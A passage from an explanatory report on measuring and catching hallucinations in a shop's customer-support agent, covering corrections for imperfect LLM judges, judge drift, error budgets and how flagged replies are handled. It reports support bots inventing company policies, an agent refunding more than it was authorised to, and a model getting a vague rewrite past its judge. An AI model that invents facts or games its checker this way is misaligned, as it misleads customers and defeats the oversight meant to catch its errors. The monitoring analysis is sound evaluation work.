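A negative estimate at least shows that the assumed specificity is too low. The detector flags 11.4% of all answers, so if it is any better than guessing, it flags at most 11.4% of the sound ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on how bad the judge can be into the estimate.

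Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining labels to shorten the interval. Under their rule, the shop would get about 170 sound answers in every 200 labels, but a margin of ±1 point would still take about 6,800 sound answers. If people ignored the detector and labelled a random sample of traffic, they would need about 750 answers for the same margin.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone. If the true rate is 2% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both would have to be just over 98%. The condition is easier to meet when the true rate is near 50%. Even so, none of the seven judges they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

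The correction is more useful when the judge is more accurate and the target is more common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On a labelled set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a J of 0.84. The study calculated a 95% interval by recomputing the rate 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and randomly varied values for sensitivity and specificity, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. It sampled whole papers because comments on the same paper aren't independent. The shop could sample whole conversations in the same way.

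### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a detector's verdicts on a large amount of unlabelled traffic. It measures how much the detector's hallucination rate differs from the human labellers' rate on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the detector's rate on the unlabelled answers, without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

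Suppose people label 200 random answers and find four hallucinations, while the detector flags 23 of the same 200. The detector overcounted by 19 in 200, or 9.5 percentage points. The shop subtracts this from 11.4% and gets 1.9%.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and lets the detector adjust it:

θ = human rate + λ × (detector's rate on unlabelled traffic − detector's rate on labelled answers)

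Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The best value depends on how informative a flag is. At the shop, a flagged answer has a 14.0% chance of being hallucinated and an unflagged one has a 0.5% chance, so the best λ is about 0.14. The estimate is then 2% + 0.14 × (11.4% − 11.5%), which is almost exactly the 2% rate from the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the labelled answers are a random sample, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing, and PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as PPI. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.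 In several comparisons, the intervals for the judges' raw rates never contained the true value.

The next table applies the formulas to the shop, with 200 labels and the detector's verdicts on all its traffic.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.0 points |
| PPI | ±4.2 points |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points |
| Human labels on 80 flagged and 120 unflagged answers, reweighted | ±1.4 points |

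With PPI++, the detector's 100,000 verdicts improve the estimate only about as much as 20 extra human labels would, because a detector that wrongly flags 10% of sound answers provides little information about a 2% rate. If the detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the margin of error would fall to ±1.3 points, and 200 human labels would give about the same precision as 470 without the detector.

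The shop's detector is more useful for choosing which answers people should read. The 80/120 split follows Neyman allocation, which assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Flagged answers make up 11.4% of the traffic but get 40% of the labels because the outcome varies a lot among them.

All these margins are rough, because 200 random answers contain only about four hallucinations. A more careful interval for four in 200 runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. With the split sample, a single hallucination among the 120 unflagged answers would add 0.7 percentage points to the estimate.

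The split can also go wrong if the team uses the judge's own confidence to set it. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a group of answers whose judge scores were almost all close to 1. Those scores suggested that more labels would reveal little about the group, so its quota fell from 25 labels to five. The shop should therefore set a minimum number of labels for unflagged answers, because the errors its detector misses are among them.

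### Old labels and new agents

Chen and colleagues' ranking holds when the labels come from a random sample of current traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often label a set once, choose it to expose the judge's mistakes, and keep it for months. PPI can fail badly with such a set. If half the labelled answers were hallucinated, the shop's detector would flag 45% of the set. PPI would add five points to the detector's rate on live traffic to correct this apparent undercount, giving an estimate of 16.4%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 2%, because it uses only the detector's error rates, which don't depend on the mix of hallucinated and correct answers.

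Most versions of PPI also assume that the team's earlier findings don't influence which answers it labels next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A reviewer who finds a false refund and then looks for more breaks that assumption, and the usual interval no longer applies.

The Rogan-Gladen correction works only if the detector's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when they aren't. Suppose the shop moves its agent to a new model whose longer replies cause the detector to flag 12% of sound answers instead of 10%. If the true hallucination rate stays at 2%, the flagged rate rises to 13.4%. Correcting this with the old specificity gives an estimate of 4.8%, and the shop may abandon a model that is just as accurate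 as the last one.

Fiedler found a real case in biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where one judge had a J of only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B but 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with an interval, before sharing labels between them. This removes much of the reduction in labeling work that sharing offers, but a team choosing between two models needs fresh labels for both.

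### Grafana's error budget

Engineers who run websites set a service-level objective (SLO), a target success rate over a fixed period, usually below 100%. Grafana Labs' *Introduction to Grafana SLO* gives the example of answering 99% of requests within two seconds over 28 days. The remaining 1% is the error budget, the failure the target allows. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 28 days, and at a burn rate of 2 it lasts 14. An alert might page an engineer if the budget is burning fast, or only open a ticket if it is burning slowly.

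Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, a post from September 2026, extends this to agents. A judge marks each conversation as a pass or a fail, or rates it, with a cut-off for passing such as four out of five. The pass rate then replaces the share of fast responses. The post recommends separate budgets for groundedness, toxicity, cost and other qualities, because a single blended score could hide a failure in one of them. To set a budget, a team also has to decide in advance how many false answers it will tolerate.

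A detector's pass rate can be well below the share of answers that are actually grounded. Suppose the shop sets a groundedness target of 98% over 28 days and its agent meets it exactly, but the detector passes only 88.6% of the answers. The burn rate is then 11.4 / 2 = 5.7, and the error budget runs out in five days. Because the detector wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, the budget would run out in less than six days even if the agent stopped hallucinating altogether, so no improvement to the agent could raise the measured pass rate to 98%. For the dashboard to show 98% at the agent's current hallucination rate, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.6%.

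The shop could lower the target to 88.6%, the pass rate that corresponds to 2% hallucinations. This would stop the constant alarms, but the SLO would then barely detect an increase in hallucinations. If the agent began to hallucinate twice as often, the share of answers that fail would rise from 11.4% to 12.8%, a burn rate of only 1.12. A 1.4-point drop in the detector's specificity would have the same effect.

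A budget based on human labels avoids this, but is slower. tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026) suggests running two budgets, a fast one that uses automatic scores and alerts in real time, and a slow one that uses graded answers and updates weekly. Managers review the slow one. This split is sensible, but at 200 random labels a week the shop's weekly margin would be ±1.9 points, too wide to distinguish 2% from 3%. Pooling four weeks would reduce it to about ±1 point.

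### When the measured rate moves and the true rate doesn't

A change in the judge can also change the flagged rate. If an update raised the judge's specificity from 90% to 95%, the flagged rate would fall from 11.4% to 6.5%. The dashboard would show hallucinations falling by more than 40%, even though the agent was making as many mistakes as before.

Newer versions of a judge model aren't consistently stricter or more lenient than older ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a constructed test set, but the difference was small and uncertain on the wider pool of proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of that pool the same score. It still wrote a specific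 assessment of each proposal, so a person who read a few of them might not have noticed anything wrong. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, and the same model didn't have this problem on code reviews.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If scores have moved but the order of the items hasn't, the team can recalibrate. If the order has changed, the team has to score the old items again with the new judge. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. An audit of about 200 judge calls on items with known quality can distinguish these cases before the team switches judges.

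A team can't audit a hosted judge before a switch if the provider changes the model without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes setting aside some human-labelled answers, called anchors, and having the current judge keep re-scoring them alongside live traffic. The anchors never change, so a worse agent can't affect their scores. If the judge's scores on them drift from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

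The team also needs a test that it can look at every day. Li describes the usual practice as rerunning a standard statistical test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, whenever a new score arrives. Each look is another chance for a false alarm, and in Li's experiment the test raised one in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each re-scored anchor, software multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 as long as the judge is unchanged. A score of this kind has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20, however often the team looks. (Li sets the bar higher when tracking several qualities at once.)

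A second running score tracks the live traffic. If only the live score triggers an alarm, the system attributes the change to the agent. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the live score does or shortly after, the system attributes the change to the judge. Li tested this on two real changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the system detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the agent. When a stricter judge prompt lowered the live scores, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. If the team doesn't re-score the anchors often enough, the live alarm will come too long before the anchor alarm, and the system will wrongly attribute the change to the agent.

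Li also found that a single monitor pooling all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. At the shop, a run of false answers about warranties could go unnoticed if most of the questions in the average were about delivery.

Anchors can't detect a change in the traffic. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with human reviewers because it receives different cases. Suppose the shop's detector wrongly flags 5% of sound replies to simple questions and 30% of those that involve counting days. If a fifth of the questions involve counting days, the average is 10%. In January, when people return presents, that share might rise to two fifths, which would raise the average to 15%. Even if the true hallucination rate were still 2%, the flagged rate would rise to 16.3% and the corrected rate, calculated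 with the old specificity, to 9%. The judge would still score every anchor as before, so finding the error would require new labels from January's traffic.

### Complaints and ratings

Customers' complaints and ratings don't depend on a judge, but they cover only what customers notice and bother to report. The customer who was told she had 60 days will discover the error when the shop rejects her parcel, perhaps two weeks later. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may never find out. Another may give one star to a reply that correctly says her return window has closed. To convert a complaint rate into a hallucination rate, the shop would have to know what share of false answers leads to complaints, and that share probably varies with the kind of error and who gains from it.

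Complaints are more useful as an alarm. If the agent is quoting an outdated returns page, the groundedness score will stay high while customers dispute their returns with the warehouse, so a sudden rise in complaints about returns is a reason to read those conversations even when the dashboard looks normal. The shop can add the errors it finds there to its test set, but it should leave them out of the hallucination rate because it doesn't know how likely it was to find each one.

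The shop can get a similar signal from its own records without waiting for complaints. It can match each reply that promised a return with the warehouse's later decision and count the rejections. This count leaves out customers who never sent their parcel, and some rejections will have other causes, such as damage.

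## What happens after an answer is flagged, and how well does this work in practice?

At the error rates assumed so far, the shop's detector flags 11,400 of 100,000 answers a month, and about one flag in seven is correct. The shop's options depend on when the flag arrives. If the detector runs before the reply goes out, software can hold the reply back. If it runs afterwards, the customer has already read that she has 60 days, and the shop can only try to reach her before she posts the parcel.

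### Checking before or after the reply

The table compares three ways of running the same LLM judge on the shop's traffic, at about one cent per answer.

| | Every reply, before sending | Every reply, minutes later | 5% of replies, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the customer | 0.5–5 s | None | None |
| Monthly cost of the judge | $1,000 | $1,000 | $50 |
| False answers caught, out of 2,000 | 1,600, before anyone reads them | 1,600, after the customer has read them | 80 |
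| Sound replies flagged by mistake | 9,800, all held up | 9,800 | 490 |

Checking replies before they are sent prevents the most harm, but it also makes false alarms more harmful to customers. A false alarm then keeps a customer waiting for a correct answer, whereas an employee who reviews flags afterwards can dismiss it without the customer noticing. As a compromise, the shop could check every reply before it is sent with a fast classifier such as HaluGate, which usually takes under a fifth of a second, and run the slower judge afterwards. It would set the classifier's threshold high enough to stop only the most suspicious replies.

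A late check can prevent more harm when people are slower to act on the answer. The customer with the headphones probably won't get to the post office within the hour, so a correction ten minutes later saves her the postage, though it may not restore her trust in the shop. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European study in which consumers who saw incorrect advice from an AI shopping assistant felt much more strongly that the service had failed to meet their expectations. The results suggest that trust, and not the error alone, may determine whether shoppers keep using such a tool.

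Many agents can wait for a check. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use. Of the 53 who answered a question about acceptable delay, 66% allowed minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, for instance preparing requests for insurance approval. A judge that takes five seconds makes no practical difference to such agents, but customers would notice the delay in the shop's support chat.

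### Answers that appear word by word

Most chat assistants stream their answers, displaying each word as soon as the model produces it. In "You have 60 days from delivery", the false number is the third word, so the customer reads it before the detector has a complete claim to check.

The shop could hold the reply until it is complete and has been checked. Most of the extra wait would come from generating the reply. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token reply takes four seconds to generate, and a small classifier takes another tenth of a second or so to check it. With streaming, the first words would appear almost immediately.

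Releasing the reply one sentence at a time shortens the wait. A 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write, so the customer would get the first one after about half a second, and the classifier could check each later sentence while she read the one before. But some sentences look wrong until the next one arrives. "You can return headphones within 60 days. This applies only to members" is accurate, but a judge that received only the first sentence should flag it. Checks for omissions also have to wait for the end of the reply. And if the fifth sentence fails, the customer has already read four, so the software must either stop the reply there or have the model continue with a correction.

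The shop could also stream the whole answer and replace it if it fails the check. This requires control of the screen, and the customer may already have read the text or taken a screenshot. It doesn't work for speech, because a voice agent that has given a caller the wrong return period can only correct itself aloud. Checking the answer before speaking adds delay, which was the main difficulty in deploying the voice agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews, since they had to keep up with human conversation.

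### Payments and other actions that are hard to undo

Kamal Hathi, who runs the observability company Splunk, describes a hypothetical retailer in BizTech Magazine's *As Enterprises Deploy More AI Agents, Trust Depends on Visibility* (2026). The retailer authorises its support agent to issue a $600 refund, but the agent refunds $1,500.

A check pays for itself when the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of running it and following up its flags:

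θ × Se × L > c + p × r

Here θ is the hallucination rate, Se is the sensitivity and p is the flagged rate, as in the Rogan-Gladen correction. L is the part of the loss from one false answer that the check can still prevent, c is the cost of checking one answer, and r is the cost of dealing with one flag. Suppose an employee who costs $30 an hour spends three minutes on each flag, so r is $1.50. The right-hand side is then $0.01 + 0.114 × $1.50, or about $0.18. The check is worthwhile if L is more than $0.18 / (0.02 × 0.80), or about $11.

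If 2% of refunds were overpaid by $900, the expected loss would be $18 per refund, and the shop would save money by having an employee approve every refund at $1.50 each. At the same error rate, manual approval costs more than it saves when the possible loss is below about $75.

The timing of the check affects L. The check can prevent very little of the loss once the money has left the shop's account, so it has to run before the refund is sent. A delay of a few seconds, or even an hour, hardly matters to a customer who expects a refund to take days.

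Some protections don't need a language model. Ordinary code in the refund tool can reject any amount above the price on the order. The shop can also leave each refund pending for an hour so that a slow check or an employee can cancel it. Pan and colleagues found similar restrictions in practice. Some agents could only read data and write reports for engineers, and others had to pass rule-based checks in an isolated environment before their changes went live. Agents serving outside customers often followed fixed sequences of actions and needed a person's approval at critical steps.

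### Block, rewrite, warn, abstain or pass to a person

The simplest response is to block the answer and show a standard apology instead. For the shop, this would mean withholding 9,800 sound answers a month to stop 1,600 false ones, which makes sense only where a false answer is much worse than no answer.

Asking for a rewrite does less harm when the detector flags a correct answer by mistake. The software sends the reply back to the model with the judge's objection and the evidence, and asks for a new version. That version will often still be correct, only worded differently, so the customer loses just a few seconds.

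Rewriting is less dependable for replies that were actually false. Suppose half the rewrites are still false, and the detector passes 20% of those and 90% of the corrected ones. Then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, of the rewrites that pass are false. If each attempt has the same chances, allowing more attempts gets more rewrites through but doesn't change that share. The model may also get a rewrite past the judge by making it vague, as in "Returns are accepted within 30 days, or 60 for members." Judges can't always determine whether a rewrite worked, since their verdicts differed widely in Mulakkayala and colleagues' test.

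The shop can send the flagged reply with a warning that nobody has verified it. If 11.4% of the shop's replies carried this warning and six in seven of those replies were right, customers would have good reason to ignore it. Displaying the evidence would probably help more. The chat window could show the returns rule and the line "Membership: none" beside the reply "You have 60 days".

An agent that abstains tells the customer it can't establish the answer, and ideally shares what it did find and suggests where else to ask. This suits the question about the headphones' new software update, because rewriting the answer can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet.

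The shop can also pass the conversation to an employee, with the draft reply, the evidence and the judge's reason for flagging it. From 1 January 2027, a California rule will require businesses to try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or to call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If the shop sent every flagged conversation to its employees, they would get about 380 a day. At three minutes each, that is 19 hours of work, and most of it would probably arrive at busy times.

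In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and people checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample is easy to skip when employees are busy, but at the shop it would be the only part of this process that could find any of the 400 hallucinated replies the detector missed.

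### From a confirmed error to a test

After an employee confirms that a reply was false, the shop can turn the conversation into a regression test, which checks whether an old fault has returned. For the headphones, the work would go like this:

1. The employee records the right answer (the return window closed ten days ago) and the cause, in this case a misread order record.
2. An engineer copies the question, the order record and the policy from the trace, and replaces the customer's personal details with invented ones.
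3. The engineer writes a condition for passing, such as "the reply must make clear that she can no longer return the headphones". Requiring exact wording would fail correct replies.
4. The engineer adds similar cases with different answers, such as a member at 40 days and a non-member at 20. Otherwise, an agent that refused every return would pass.
5. Before each release, software runs the new model or prompt on every case, and a rule or an LLM judge applies the conditions.

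One run per case isn't enough, because the agent may get the answer right by luck. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 14 runs. If the fault appears in only 2% of runs, getting below 5% takes 149 runs.

If the agent quoted an outdated help page, the test for that error has to run the search again, because a saved search result will still contain the old rule after someone replaces the page. Someone also has to update the test's expected answers when the returns policy changes.

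Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests. Four of the other five had built their test sets from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in several fields said they started with a few questions and agreed answers, collected user conversations, and added to the set after expert review. Confirming an error can be slow, though. The developers of an AI insurance agent might learn of one only from a financial loss or a delay to a patient's approval.

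The form of the judge's output affects how much of this work it saves. A developer interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found LLM evaluation most useful when it gave examples of strengths and weaknesses instead of numerical scores. A groundedness score of 0.6 could have many causes, but an engineer who sees the membership line beside the false sentence knows where to start.

### Two invented statements that reached the public

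In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, invented a company policy. A user reported the exchange on Reddit (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*). According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied there that no such policy existed and that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines. He called the message "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". By the time his correction reached users, word of the policy had spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Fortune compared the case to an earlier one in which Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a nonexistent refund policy.

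A groundedness check could have caught Cursor's false policy before the reply went out. If the bot had retrieved the company's help pages, a judge should have found no support for the policy in them. If it had retrieved nothing, a simple rule could have blocked any statement about company policy made without a search. But a judge set to flag only contradictions might have missed the reply, because an invented policy may not contradict anything in the documents.

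The other case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in these summaries. They had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, a connection that none of the cited sources made. The errors, which became public through a lawsuit, are the kind that a groundedness check targets.

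The court also rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" may therefore not protect a shop, although this was a German decision about claims that harmed third parties, and Google planned to appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*. Companies can insure against some of the remaining risk. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London introduced a product that covers court claims by people harmed by an underperforming AI product.

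Incidents like these reach the news because somebody outside the company objects, so they can't show how often deployed assistants make things up or how many false answers the companies' own checks stopped.

### What the surveys measured

The most detailed figures on how companies monitor agents come from firms that sell monitoring tools. One of them, Splunk, which is owned by the network equipment company Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals in ten countries for its *State of Observability 2026* (October 2026). Pogorelec reports that 85% of respondents considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it. About half said their observability tools weren't designed for AI.

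The 58% figure measures respondents' confidence. Gibson (2026), in *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, more cautiously describes it as the share who "claim they're effective" at having visibility into hallucinations. Nobody tested the respondents' systems on a set of known hallucinations to count how many they caught. The 56% who couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output come from the same survey. If both figures cover the full sample, at least 14% of respondents (58 + 56 − 100) believe they catch hallucinations effectively even though they can't measure output quality.

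Splunk's competitors have asked related questions. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) summarises a survey that New Relic produced with the research firm ETR. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), also produced with ETR, covers executives, and the company's *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) covers a wider group of practitioners.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
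|---|---|---|
| New Relic, reported by Young | 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners | 25% of organisations run agents in production without any monitoring |
| Grafana Labs, executives | 300 IT and engineering decision-makers | 85% are comfortable with AI investigating faults in read-only mode, and 52% with AI fixing them entirely by itself |
| Grafana Labs, practitioners | More than 1,300 people in 76 countries | 14% use observability for live applications built on language models, up from 5% in 2025 |

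Grafana Labs' 14% is hard to reconcile with Splunk's 58%. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Grafana Labs collected its answers between October 2025 and January 2026, and companies have deployed many agents since. The surveys also differed in their questions and respondents, and Grafana Labs calls the 14% probably the least reliable statistic in its survey. Elastic, another vendor, found that 85% of respondents planned to monitor their language model applications and 8% had finished setting this up.

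All these companies benefit if readers conclude that hallucinations are a serious problem and that most organisations are badly equipped to handle them. This may have influenced which questions the companies asked and which results they put in the headlines, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Pan and colleagues' study doesn't promote a product, though its funders include Amazon, Google and IBM. In it, 74% of respondents said they evaluated their agents with human review, 52% with LLM judges and 42% with fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. The results also cover only agents that had reached at least the pilot stage. The 74% includes review during development, so it isn't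 the share of live answers that a person reads.

### Who is responsible, and who pays

In Splunk's survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided who is responsible for monitoring AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, adds that 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it.

The shop could easily have this problem. If the agent quotes an outdated returns page, its engineers will find nothing wrong with the agent, and the data team will find that the judge scored the reply correctly against the page. The customer service department, which owns the page, may never receive the flag. One person needs to be responsible for sorting flags by cause and sending each to the team that can fix it, even if that person does none of the fixing.

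Cost is another reason why monitoring falls short. In the same survey, 57% said that observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and half had received an unexpected telemetry bill during the year. The 57% is surprisingly high, but Gibson's wording is that telemetry costs had "eclipsed" infrastructure costs, which could include companies where this happened only during a spike. In *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026), Hathi says that a production agent emits four to five times as much telemetry. He has an interest in the subject, but an increase is plausible because each model call repeats the text of earlier steps.

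A company can cut the bill by storing full content for fewer conversations or deleting it sooner, but either choice reduces what a detector can check. If the shop kept the text of only 5% of conversations and a customer complained two weeks later about a rejected parcel, it would usually have no record of what the agent had read. Deleting duplicate copies of an order record would save money without reducing what a detector can check.

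### Does checking cancel the gain?

Pogorelec reports that the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's reasoning is now called the "verification tax". In Splunk's survey, 86% of respondents said AI had helped them detect problems faster, and 36% called the improvement significant. Another 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, and Palmer cites the time spent double-checking as one of the main reasons. These answers are about agents that help engineers diagnose faults, and they are based on respondents' impressions rather than timed work.

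For the shop, the result depends on how many replies people check and how long each check takes. If an employee needs a minutes to answer a question without the agent and b minutes to check the agent's reply, and people check a share f of the replies, then

time saved = 1 − f × b / a

Suppose answering a question by hand takes six minutes (a) and checking a reply takes three (b). Answering all 100,000 questions by hand would take 10,000 hours a month. Checking only the flagged replies takes 570 hours, and writing proper answers to the 1,600 false ones takes another 160, so the shop still saves about 93% of the time. If employees checked every reply, the saving would fall to about half. If they also had to look up the order and the policy, each check could take as long as answering the question and the saving would disappear, so it is useful to attach the evidence to every flag.

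APMdigest reports a survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace in which people still verified 69% of agents' decisions. At the shop, checking 69% of replies would reduce the saving to roughly two thirds.

Checking AI output also doesn't always prevent repair work later. New Relic (2026) commissioned a survey of 200 US technology managers whose companies use AI to write software. At the time of review, 94% rated AI-written code above code written by people. Once the code was in use, 78% reported more incidents, and 86% said senior staff were spending more time fixing code. This suggests reviewers were too easily satisfied, though companies may also have had more incidents because they were releasing more code. The survey's headline figures don't show whether the extra repair time exceeded the time saved in writing the code.

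The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed generally found agents worthwhile, and said that even agents that took minutes were ten times faster than people. But the study covered deployed agents, so it would have missed projects that teams abandoned because checking took too long. A company can better judge whether its own agent saves time by recording how long employees spend on each flagged conversation and comparing the total with the time they used to spend answering the same kinds of question.
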